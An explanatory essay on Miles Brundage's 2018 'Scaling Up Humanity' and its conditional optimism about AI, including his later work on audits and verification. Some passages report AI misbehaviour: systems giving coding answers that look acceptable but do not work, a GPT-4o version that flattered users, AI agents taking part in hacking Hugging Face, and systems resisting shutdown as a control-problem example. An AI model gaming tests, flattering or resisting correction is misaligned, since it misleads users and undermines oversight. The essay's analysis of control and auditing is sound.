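# Miles Brundage's "Scaling Up Humanity": The Case for Conditional Optimism about AI

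## How the essay came to be written

*Scaling Up Humanity: The Case for Conditional Optimism about Artificial Intelligence* is an essay by Miles Brundage, a researcher in technology policy, on what humanity might gain from artificial intelligence (AI). The European Parliament published it in March 2018 as one of four short essays under the title *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Brundage uses "conditional optimism" to mean the view that AI could turn out extremely well if people solve certain technical, ethical and political problems. Someone can hold this view and still doubt that people will solve those problems.

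### The workshop in Brussels

The essay grew out of a talk at a workshop held by the European Parliament's Science and Technology Options Assessment body (STOA), which was set up in 1987. STOA (2014) describes its task as giving the Parliament's members and committees independent evidence on new technologies, with help from outside experts. A panel of members of the European Parliament (MEPs) is politically responsible for its work. In 2015 the panel grew to 24 MEPs from eight committees (Kuljanic and McCormack, 2016). STOA has since been renamed the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, though it keeps the old abbreviation, and it opened a Centre for AI in 2019, according to *European Parliament*, a profile by EPTA, the network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices. In 2017 AI was still one topic among many. The agenda for STOA's September meeting that year lists the AI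 workshop with others on innovative medical treatments and regional policy, and also includes a proposed project on internet addiction (STOA, 2017).

María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish MEP from the liberal ALDE group who sat on the STOA panel, proposed the workshop. She explains why in the foreword to the four essays, which the Parliament also published in Spanish as Bentley, Brundage and colleagues (2018), *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* In February 2017 the Parliament had adopted a report recommending civil-law rules for robots, and she recalls that many members were probably hearing for the first time about ideas such as legal personality for machines. She thought any useful law in this area had to start from a conversation with experts, so she asked STOA for an event on whether one could be optimistic about AI and trust it to benefit society.

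STOA held the event at the Parliament in Brussels on 19 October 2017. Its full title was "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?" The panel was given the second question, whose wording already slightly favoured optimism. In the announcement, *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?*, Boucher (2017) promised that the main speaker would introduce "rational optimism". Häggström (2024), one of the panellists, recalled that the prominence of optimism and pessimism in the event's framing and marketing had provoked him to discuss what the two words mean.

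Eva Kaili, the Greek MEP who then chaired STOA, welcomed the audience, and Giménez Barbat chaired the session. Steven Pinker, an experimental psychologist at Harvard who wrote *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), a book on the long decline of violence, gave the opening lecture. According to the summary in Boucher and Lawrie's *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (2017), Pinker used long-run measurements of human wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress and has every reason for optimism about the future in general. He left the panel to discuss whether that optimism should extend to AI.

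The four speakers came from different disciplines. Peter J. Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, denied that AI would ever have the general intelligence to threaten humanity. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, argued that even a small chance of very grave harm deserves serious attention. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, wanted to replace the contest between optimists and pessimists with rational risk management. Brundage, the policy researcher, told the audience that AI could affect people's lives in large and varied ways, and that it was worth thinking carefully about how to steer its development.

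Data Science Central's undated article *AI needs further demystification and democratisation* gives a fuller account of his talk. In this account, Brundage called conditional optimism appropriate as long as people deal with the technical and governance challenges, and he warned against reading human traits into machines. He also held out the prospect of an ethical leisure society, in which nobody needs to work, and of "Pareto improvements", the economists' term for changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. The main argument of the later essay was therefore already in the talk. The audience asked about quantum computing, about using AI to identify terrorists, and about whether interpreters, on whom the European Parliament relies, should fear for their future.

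Four days after the debate, Häggström (2017) wrote in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week* that the event had "turned out OK" on the whole and that he had enjoyed debating with Pinker, Brundage and Metzinger. He also objected at length to Pinker's reasons for not discussing catastrophic risk from AI, complained about Bentley's manners, and wished there had been time to discuss the risk question in more depth. Häggström was part of the dispute, so his account of its tone gives only one side. At STOA's annual lecture later that year, Carlos Moedas, the European Commissioner for research, concluded that people should fear incompetent machines rather than intelligent ones. Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie (2017), in *How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?*, took this as an echo of the October workshop.

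### From talks to a publication

After the workshop, the four panellists developed their talks into position papers. Pinker did not write one, but he endorsed the volume as a "superb collection, from real experts", which Boucher (2018) quoted at the top of the announcement, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*. The writing went fairly quickly, and by 22 December 2017 Häggström (2017), in *Three papers on AI futurology*, had listed his own contribution as accepted. The European Parliament's official record of *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) dates its publication to 26 March 2018 and describes the contents as "four opinion pieces" with "diverging perspectives". Philip Boucher of STOA's staff was the official responsible for the volume and wrote its introduction.

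Boucher's introduction, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted, explains that STOA gave the authors "carte blanche to set out their arguments on their own terms". This explains much of what is in the collection. Bentley wrote a polemic in the form of three laws, and Metzinger wrote a set of recommendations to the European Union. Brundage was free to write about benefits at length and risks only briefly, since nobody had asked him to weigh one against the other.

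The European Parliament did not adopt conditional optimism or any of the other three positions in the collection, although its name is on the cover. A disclaimer at the front describes the collection as background material for members and staff. It states that the authors are solely responsible for the content and that their opinions do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's official position.

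The two introductory texts differ in how optimistic they are about AI. Giménez Barbat's foreword sides with the optimists. She warns against legislating on problems that do not exist and blames exaggerated fears of AI on an ancestral human tendency towards pessimism. She takes from Brundage the idea that AI will bring about a society of greater wellbeing. She mentions that his optimism has conditions but still presents this outcome as a prediction, whereas Brundage writes that the development of AI guarantees none of the good outcomes he describes. Boucher is more reserved. He writes that if there were a single rational position on AI's future, it would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear".

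### Brundage and the gap he saw

At the time, Brundage was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large, long-range questions about humanity's future, including the risk of extinction. He was also a doctoral candidate in Arizona State University's Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology programme. The podcast Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) listed both affiliations in its notes to an interview with him, released in January 2018, between the workshop and the essay's publication. The interview covered the same three benefits as the essay, in the same order. It also covered several objections: that AI might speed up some processes and leave others behind, that people would use it for malicious purposes, and that a society of leisure might be no utopia. It ended with a discussion of how the audience at the Parliament had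 received his arguments.

Brundage was familiar with worries about AI. He was the first-named author of a report on the malicious use of AI that came out in the same year as the essay, which cites it. He thanks Stuart Armstrong and Carrick Flynn, among other colleagues, for comments, and each of them co-wrote a paper on the dangers or politics of advanced AI that the essay also cites. Brundage had written about the hopeful side of AI too, in an earlier paper on the future of work, education and leisure.

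Brundage gives his reason for writing in the first paragraph. He observes that the risks of AI had recently received a lot of attention, but he saw "little systematic discussion" of how exactly the technology could do good over the long run. He cites two works as examples of the attention to risk. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues at book length that very capable machines could escape human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turns part of that worry into research problems for engineers.

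Brundage does not survey the earlier literature to show that it lacked a systematic case for optimism about AI, so the claim rests on his judgement as someone who worked in the field. It is believable if "systematic" is read narrowly. Enthusiasm about AI was common in 2017, and the essay itself cites Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a long and very hopeful book about the merging of humans and machines. But Bostrom had set out step by step how AI might do immense harm, and Brundage wanted the same kind of account, with named mechanisms, of how it might do immense good. He acknowledges that the essay is one-sided, describing it as an exercise in examining AI's benefits more closely, and says readers should not take it as a prediction.

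### AI and expert opinion in 2017

Brundage defines AI as research and engineering that uses digital technology to build systems, often ones that learn, for tasks commonly thought to require intelligence when a human or animal performs them. By this definition AI was already widespread in 2017, in search engines, phone speech recognition and online translation. Progress had been very fast for some years, after decades with few results. His examples of recent success are Go, where programs had moved quickly from human to superhuman play, and several image-processing tasks on which machines now outperformed people. Speech recognition did not yet match humans in every setting, but it often saved time for users who preferred not to type.

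Brundage does not mention the general-purpose language models that later came to dominate the field, and the systems he does mention each did one kind of thing. Bentley, writing for the same volume, could still write that no AI was able to use a single method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complicated video game and plan an investment strategy. In 2017, anyone who expected such specialised programs to lead to machines that could do any human task had to argue for it, and experts disagreed about when it might happen.

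Brundage opens with that disagreement. Some experts expected human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people, "in the next few decades", while others thought it much further off. For this he cites a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Bentley quotes a figure from the same survey, a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. He dismisses it by comparing it with a 1961 forecast by Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computer science, who expected something close to science-fiction robots to come out of the laboratory within ten or fifteen years. Brundage's argument doesn't depend on the 2017 forecasts, which are now dated. He takes no position on how long automating all human work would take, and claims only that it is possible in principle and likely to happen at some point, because human thought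 and behaviour are physical processes that other physical systems can eventually imitate.

Experts were just as divided on whether AI would do good or harm. Brundage cites figures from the research project AI Impacts showing that some felt certain of an extremely good outcome, while others thought an extremely harmful one likely, perhaps even human extinction. This disagreement matters more to his case than the one over dates, because if informed people could believe either outcome, it made sense to ask what the good one would consist of and what it would take to reach it.

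Two terms recur throughout the collection. The control problem is how to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals we want without causing harm or resisting human control. A system could cause harm without rebelling, for example by doing damage while it is still learning or by misunderstanding what people have asked of it. A superintelligence is a machine that clearly surpasses humans across the whole range of intellectual abilities, so a program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. The control problem looks most serious for a superintelligence because it might outwit the people who are supposed to correct it. Bentley and Häggström disagree largely about whether anyone will ever build one. Brundage mostly writes about powerful or advanced AI, and some of what he hopes for requires far less than superintelligence. Machine translation, one of his favourite examples,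 was already saving millions of people time in 2017 despite making many mistakes.

The essay is about six pages long. After the introduction, Brundage describes the properties of AI that could let it greatly affect human welfare, for better or worse. The main one is scalable competence, the ability to perform tasks that need intelligence, combined with software's capacity to be copied and sped up. A short section then lists the conditions for success, including a solution to the control problem, and he assumes from there on that humanity has met them. The longest part describes three benefits. The first is task expedition, in which AI would get tasks done much faster, including some that humans could never do. The second is improved coordination, in which AI would help people and institutions make and keep agreements on a larger scale. The third is the leisure society, in which everyone would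 have a high standard of living without having to work. The conclusion combines these into a picture of a prosperous civilisation spreading into space, and names several ways humanity might still fail to reach it.

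## What the optimism depends on

In his chapter of the volume by Bentley and colleagues, Brundage starts with a description of AI that an optimist and a pessimist could both accept. He identifies three properties that could give AI a very large effect on human welfare, then lists what has to go right for that effect to be good.

### Three properties of AI

Brundage gives most weight to scalable competence, which combines the ability to do work that needs intelligence with the ease of copying software and running it faster. The two rarely came together before AI, because most software did only routine work and people can't be copied. The thousandth human translator takes as long to train as the first, while a machine-translation program serves millions of users at once, and an improvement can reach all of them quickly. Brundage also points to speed, comparing the billions of operations per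 second of one computing unit with hundreds for a unit of the brain. The comparison is rough, since a brain has billions of cells working in parallel, and it doesn't follow that a computer thinks millions of times faster than a person.

People can also, in principle, give a powerful AI system almost any goal. Brundage takes this idea, the orthogonality thesis, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that high intelligence does not bring any particular goals with it, so a very capable system could work for an admirable, trivial or terrible end. The remaining property is AI's potential to exceed human performance. AI had already done this by 2018 in narrow fields such as Go, and Brundage expects that it could eventually do so in decision-making generally.

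Each property can do harm in the same way that it helps. A biased lending program repeats its mistake in every branch of a bank, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the customers who come to one desk. A system that plans deliveries of medicine could plan an attack if someone gave it a different goal. A machine better than any human at chemistry might find a drug that nobody else would have found, but its supervisors might be unable to check its work. The properties are therefore a reason to expect AI to have large effects, but whether those effects are good depends on the conditions.

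### The conditions

Brundage sets out the conditions for his optimism in one paragraph. He compares AI to electricity, which also had countless social consequences, but says AI will serve a far wider variety of purposes. Some people will use it maliciously, and others will do harm unintentionally. His example of unintended harm is algorithmic bias, in which a program treats some groups unfairly, often because it learned from data that reflect past unfairness.

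Brundage considered solving the control problem perhaps the most important condition. He thought extreme failures of control, such as a system preventing people from switching it off, were unlikely with the AI of 2018 because its abilities were so limited compared with people's. But he thought a solution was essential for much more powerful systems to do good.

His political conditions are that power and wealth do not become unduly concentrated, and that developers avoid racing one another. Every company or country in a race might prefer that all of them took care. But careful testing takes time, and a developer who expects rivals to skip it has a reason to skip it too, since the winner gets most of the advantage while everyone shares the risk of an accident.

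From there on, Brundage assumes that people have solved all these problems, to keep the discussion focused. He does not estimate how likely they are to succeed, propose policies for getting there, or say who has to act. He returns to the question briefly in his conclusion, where he sees no contradiction in a highly intelligent machine that works for human welfare without resisting or resenting its role, and knows of no reason why the political problems should be insurmountable. At most this shows that success is possible, and people may still be likely to fail.

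The list also groups together quite different problems. Societies already gain a lot from computers despite biased software and computer crime, so for those conditions it may be enough to keep the harm tolerable. Controlling a superintelligence may leave no such margin for error, because people might not get a chance to correct a first mistake.

Some of the conditions also conflict. If a single laboratory developed all advanced AI, it would have no rival to race, but it would hold an alarming amount of power. Having dozens of laboratories would disperse power but increase the pressure to cut corners. Brundage later listed this trade-off among the open questions of AI strategy in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, a blog post from October 2024. He suggested that several countries might share a veto over large uses of computing power, which could combine concentrated safety work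 with dispersed control, though he thought this might be hard to implement. The same trade-off comes up in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post whose author accepts some restrictions for safety but worries about any that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a few. The author thinks a future controlled by a small unelected group would be bad even if everyone were materially well off.

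Avoiding a race may also require better coordination, which is one of the three benefits Brundage expects from AI. But rival developers would have to coordinate before AI was powerful enough to help them much. Brundage's interview with Philosophical Disquisitions had a segment on whether people can create safe AI without global coordination, but the essay leaves the question open. Weaker AI systems could help people reach the agreements that make stronger ones safe to build, but only if the helpful systems arrive before the dangerous ones.

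### Whether the conditional has any content

Häggström reviewed the volume four days after it came out, in a blog post called *A spectacularly uneven AI report*. He praised Brundage for being very clear about the difference between conditional optimism and the ordinary kind, which is a prediction that AI will have good consequences. On Häggström's reading, Brundage says the result could be extremely good if AI neither wipes out humanity nor throws it permanently into "the jaws of Moloch". Moloch is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competitive pressures that drag everyone into a situation nobody wanted.

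Häggström introduces the condition with the words "if it has good consequences" and concludes that the outcome would be very good. The obvious objection is that this seems to amount to little more than "if it goes well, it goes well". Brundage's list is open to a similar objection, because he says that humanity must avoid many bad outcomes but names only some of them. If his defenders could blame every later disappointment on a condition that somebody failed to meet, no evidence could count against his view.

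The reply is that people could avoid disaster without reaching an extraordinarily good future. They could keep AI under control, prevent most misuse and avoid a race, and then find that AI helped them about as much as earlier inventions had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe something like this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies, and they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but did not create a society of universal leisure. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, humanity could meet Brundage's conditions and still never reach the future he describes. So the conditional claim has content, as long as its defenders set the conditions in advance and don't include the outcome among them.

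Brundage's claim would still be difficult to refute. He claims only that an extremely good outcome is possible once people have met the conditions, so one well-governed but unremarkable future would not prove him wrong. A critic would have to show that something else keeps the gains small however well people govern AI. It is also unclear which failures would count as unmet conditions and which as disappointing outcomes. For example, Brundage mentions a system that at first seems to reflect human values but eventually leads to cultural stagnation and weakens people. This could mean that people hadn't solved the control problem, or that they had and the results were still disappointing.

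Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, separates the two questions with numbers. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future given that humanity survives. If a catastrophe leaves a future worth nothing, then:

expected value of the future = Surviving × Flourishing

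Brundage's conditional claim concerns only Flourishing, not Surviving. He describes how good the best futures could be, which isn't enough to estimate Flourishing, because an expected value averages over good and mediocre futures.

Brundage's essay doesn't estimate how likely its conditions are to be met, and anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI needs that probability. Suppose success is worth 100 units and failure is worth minus 100. With a 90 per cent chance of meeting the conditions, building AI has an expected value of 80. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected value is minus 40. The essay is consistent with either probability. In *Don’t worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, the philosopher Nicholas Agar considers a catastrophe very improbable and thinks it rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem. Brundage assumes a solution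 only for the sake of argument, so a reader can agree with his whole essay and still reject Agar's advice.

### The hypothesis that AI is necessary

Brundage also starts from a stronger hypothesis, that AI is necessary for each of the three benefits. He needs this hypothesis to answer people who think AI is too risky for anyone to develop, because it implies that giving up AI means giving up the benefits too.

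Conditional optimism is the claim that a wonderful future is possible with AI if people meet the conditions. The necessity hypothesis is the separate claim that such a future is impossible without AI. Someone could think AI is indispensable but doubt that it will ever do much good, or expect great things from it but believe there are other ways to get them. The necessity hypothesis is easier to refute, because a critic needs to find only one way of achieving one of the benefits without AI.

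Some of Brundage's own points support such a critic. He says that humans would eventually make some of the scientific advances he hopes for without AI, so AI would only speed those up. He notes that people have long created governments and international institutions to help them cooperate, even if these tools are limited. He also allows that a society could reach universal leisure by political means without advanced AI, though at a lower standard of living. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as the claim that people need AI for the fastest or richest version of each benefit.

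Even in its strong form, the necessity hypothesis would not settle when to build advanced AI. Humanity could wait for decades, work on the control problem, and still get the benefits later. People who died in the meantime would miss out, which is a real drawback of waiting. But the hypothesis is an argument against giving up AI for good and has little force against a long delay.

### Brundage's later work on the conditions

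After 2018 Brundage worked mainly on the problems that the essay had assumed away. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked how outsiders can tell whether an AI developer keeps its promises. By then many companies had adopted ethical principles, but these were not binding and were often unclear in practice. The report recommends "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can check against evidence. It compares AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the laws, technologies and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

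The ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. The first is to set up a task force to work out how to organise and pay for third-party audits. Another is for standards bodies to develop requirements for audit trails, which record how people built and used a system and would help investigators trace the cause of an accident. A third is for at least one laboratory to measure in detail how much computing power a single project uses. These measures matter for development races because a developer who can check that competitors follow good practice has less reason to cut corners. Brundage and colleagues concede that verification alone would not be enough, since nobody can verify every important claim, and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

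By then Brundage was working at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. He stayed for more than six years, starting as a research scientist and ending as senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. His teams started the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and led work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and tests. He left in October 2024, explaining in a post that he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely, and that he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

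He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either, but he left open whether they were on track to be ready in time. The post fills one gap in the 2018 essay by outlining who has to act. Brundage thinks that AI will benefit everyone only if people in government, industry, non-profits and civil society make deliberate choices to that end. A few years earlier, he had argued that predicting when AI would reach certain abilities was not necessarily the best use of people's time. He had since changed his mind, having concluded that most policymakers act only when they think a situation is urgent.

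In a September 2025 chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage predicted that, unless people made serious efforts to prevent it, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than humans by the end of 2027. He also argues there that developers are already cutting corners. He writes that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. He accepts that better safety procedures explain some of the change. But he argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, yet OpenAI had recently had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The companies' own policies are better evidence than a few cases like this, which do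 not establish a trend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each state that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do.

Brundage's remedy is to set baseline safety and security standards, check that developers follow them, and give companies and countries a reason to take part. The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees about the danger of speed, arguing in the same collection that the greater danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She argues that faster and more open development could make the world more stable. Her argument depends on openness, though, and the collection's editors point out that competition may make openness less likely.

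In January 2026 Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, an idea that goes back to the 2020 report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors use secure access to non-public information to check companies' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with relevant standards. A podcast summary from *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) describes AVERI's case for examining whole organisations instead of individual models. For example, an audit of one model could miss weak security elsewhere in the company.

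In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argues that people need not agree about catastrophic risk to support audits, since it makes no sense for companies to check their own work even if AI is an ordinary technology. He asked several AI systems to score how much outside scrutiny AI and other technologies receive. The results suggested that scrutiny usually increases either suddenly, after an accident that kills many people, or slowly over decades. He warns readers not to take the details seriously, and scores produced this way are weak evidence. AVERI has its own ties to the industry it wants audited. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, have offered it free use of their models, and some of its donors are current or former employees of such companies, although no single donor provides most of its money. In the same post, Brundage describes a great future as plausible "if we play our cards right".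 His optimism is still conditional, but he now has a much more detailed idea of what it depends on.

### Control and racing in 2026

Nobody had solved the control problem by late 2026. A year earlier, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage had written that developers could make AI systems steadily more capable but had no reliable way to understand or control them. Some systems, when given a coding problem, produced an answer that they expected people to accept instead of one that worked. A system can cheat like this even if it understands the task. Brundage thought it was getting easier to build systems that know what people want, and that the harder part was making them care about it. He saw reason to hope for solutions but knew of no comprehensive ones.

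The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes the competition to develop AI as two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He wrote in June that neither was regulated in any meaningful sense and that there was little sign of an arms-control agreement on AI. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reject the idea that the United States and China are in a race, and think such a race would not be worth running. But governments can behave as if they were racing whether or not they are. Arbel and Tokson themselves note that President Trump rescinded basic safety-reporting requirements for AI companies, and that the White House later titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

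Some of the people building these systems want to be able to slow down. According to the think tank IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems help develop their successors, through international coordination. IFP then made its own proposals, including that the United States use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Clark (2026) lists the proposals in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research. Some would extend the American lead to give the country more time to manage the risks, and others would keep international cooperation possible. A longer lead could give American developers time for safety work, but it could also convince China that it has to race harder.

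## The three benefits and how well they hold up

The three benefits Brundage describes in *Scaling Up Humanity* require different levels of AI capability. AI already speeds up many tasks, but a society without work would need machines that can do almost every job.

### Task expedition

In his chapter for Bentley and colleagues, Brundage starts with tools such as machine translation, which are worse than people but still useful because they take over tedious work. He then applies the idea to science and engineering, where the tasks need far more intelligence. AI would only speed up some discoveries, but people may be unable to make others without it because human memory is limited.

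Brundage sees no clear limits on what very advanced AI could achieve except the laws of physics. Those laws allow much faster computers, stronger materials and cheaper energy. He also hopes for atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would build things atom by atom to exact designs, and he sees no clear reason why people must always grow old.

But physical processes also limit how fast discoveries can happen. A translation is complete as soon as the program produces it, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Suppose a new drug takes four years of thinking and planning and six years of trials. AI that thinks a hundred times faster would cut the four years to about two weeks, but the drug would still take just over six years. Scientists could replace some trials with simulations, but only where they understand the process well enough to simulate it.

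Mathematics needs no laboratory, and AI did extremely well at it in 2026. That August, Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) described an OpenAI system that had produced new mathematical results with proofs that other people could check. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, and had helped to solve long-open problems. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at software engineering.

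The research group Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, also tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the 11 tasks in *The Epoch Brief*, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models averaged 65 per cent in October. Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its overall index of AI capabilities.

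One likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can often check whether a proof is valid, while nobody has a similar test for whether a research question is worth asking or which result belongs in the first paragraph. Developers can therefore train and test models much more easily on proofs than on research judgement. The 2026 results support Brundage's claim that AI can speed up work needing great intelligence, but so far much more strongly for problems with checkable answers. In other sciences the gains may come from more ordinary help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that biologists acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models for tasks such as reading the literature, writing and coding.

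Even where AI speeds things up, the rest of society may not keep pace. John Danaher's podcast interview with Brundage, *Brundage on the Case for Conditional Optimism about AI* (2018), has a segment on this "problem of speed mismatches". If engineers with AI can design ten times as many medicines or power stations, regulators and courts that work at their old speed will face a queue, and might approve things without checking them properly. The volume of work could be very large. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly two billion AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in the near future if they run on cheap models.

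This was already a problem for AI itself in 2026. Taylor, who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls the growing gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to check it "verification asymmetry". Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. AI could do some of the checking, which works well for mathematical proofs. It would help less with decisions that need public consent. A parliament takes months over a law partly because people need time to find out how it would affect them and to object, and a faster computer doesn't shorten that time.

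### Improved coordination

People often fail to cooperate even when all of them would gain from it. Two countries might both be better off without an arms race, yet each does best by secretly arming while the other keeps its promise not to. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Brundage thinks such situations are hard to resolve because governments can't see enough of what the other side is doing and can't tell whether its intentions are honest.

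Brundage suggests that AI could strengthen weak monitoring by gathering and analysing information from online activity, cameras and small, cheap drones on a much larger scale than human inspectors could. He thinks this might make it easier to enforce agreements on arms control, environmental repair and cybercrime, for example by helping to catch people who secretly sell nuclear know-how.

Brundage's remedy for untrustworthy people is to take them out of some decisions. An employee of the US National Security Agency might misuse surveillance data for personal reasons. If an AI system did the work instead, auditors could inspect its code to make sure that nobody sees data without authorization. He also mentions homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data without decrypting it. An inspector's software could search a company's records for signs of a violation while they stayed encrypted,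 so the inspector would not see them. Someone would still need a key to read the result, and inspecting the software's code wouldn't prove that the company had handed over genuine records.

A made-up example shows how much monitoring could change. Two countries sign an agreement. If both keep it, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does. Now suppose that monitors catch a cheat with probability p and that a cheat they catch pays a penalty of 4. Then:

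expected payoff from cheating on a country that keeps the agreement = 5 − 4p

| Chance of detection | Cheating when the other country keeps the agreement | Cheating when the other country cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 |
| 30% | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| 70% | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Keeping the agreement, for comparison | 3 | 0 |

With a 30 per cent chance of detection, cheating on an honest partner yields 3.8 points, more than the 3 points for keeping the agreement. At 70 per cent, it yields only 2.2. The break-even point is 50 per cent, so better monitoring could turn an agreement that nobody expects to last into one that both sides want to keep.

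The example depends on someone being able to impose the penalty. Without the penalty, a lone cheat gets 5 points even if everyone finds out. A country's courts can punish a company, but no court can reliably punish a great power. Countries that deal with each other for years can retaliate by ending their cooperation, which may be enough to protect a trade agreement. Such retaliation would be little use against a country that had gained a decisive military advantage by cheating.

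Suppose the monitors also wrongly accuse an honest country 20 per cent of the time, and it receives the same penalty as a cheat. Keeping the agreement is then worth 2.2 points on average, the same as cheating with a 70 per cent chance of detection. Monitoring that catches most cheats may therefore fail to deter cheating if it also accuses too many honest countries.

Recent attempts to investigate AI with AI suggest that reliability is a problem. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The small METR team had AI read much of this material and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. People could hardly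 have read so much in time, which supports Brundage's point about scale. But the team ended up unsure whether its AI tools had accurately reported what the agents did.

Monitors also need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing the verification of AI companies' commitments too early, because the companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. A promise to develop AI safely gives inspectors nothing to count, unlike a treaty that limits warheads. Proving compliance without revealing sensitive information is also hard, and Brundage called this a major barrier to arms control in his 2024 post on leaving OpenAI. He thought overcoming it would take innovation, so he no longer treated the techniques in the essay as a ready answer.

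The most serious objection to the coordination argument is that governments could use the same tools against their own citizens. In the 2018 essay, Brundage acknowledges that governments have abused surveillance and says he does not mean to play this down. He also warns that a state could use AI to automate surveillance, coercion and the crushing of dissent, and become an authoritarian regime more durable than any before it, perhaps on a global scale.

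His remedy for corruption could make this worse. Replacing the people who run surveillance with software removes officials who abuse power, but also those who leak evidence of a crime or refuse to arrest a protester. Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some have fallen when those people stopped obeying. Audited code protects citizens only while the government lets independent auditors in and accepts their findings. Improved coordination therefore depends heavily on Brundage's condition that power does not become too concentrated, and monitoring can itself concentrate power if governments introduce it carelessly.

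### The leisure society

If machines could do all human work, which Brundage considers possible in principle, people would have to renegotiate how they earn a living. Governments might pay everyone a minimum income, or ban automation in certain jobs to keep people working. Some customers might still pay for a human to do a job. Brundage also explores a leisure society, in which people would spend their time on things they find rewarding in themselves, such as art, learning, games, friends and bringing up children. He presents this as a possible and potentially very valuable outcome, but doesn't recommend it or call it the most likely one.

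Brundage sets a minimum for how good life could be. If machines can do every task, he sees no clear physical limit to giving everyone a life at least as good as the best anyone has lived so far. Material goods might not be enough, so he adds virtual reality and AI companions that could offer an almost unlimited range of experiences. The estimate is plausible for comfort and health, since a future society could give everyone better medicine than any king ever had. Achievement is harder to provide for everyone, because only one person can be the first to make a discovery, and a simulation of making it would not satisfy someone who wanted to find out something new.

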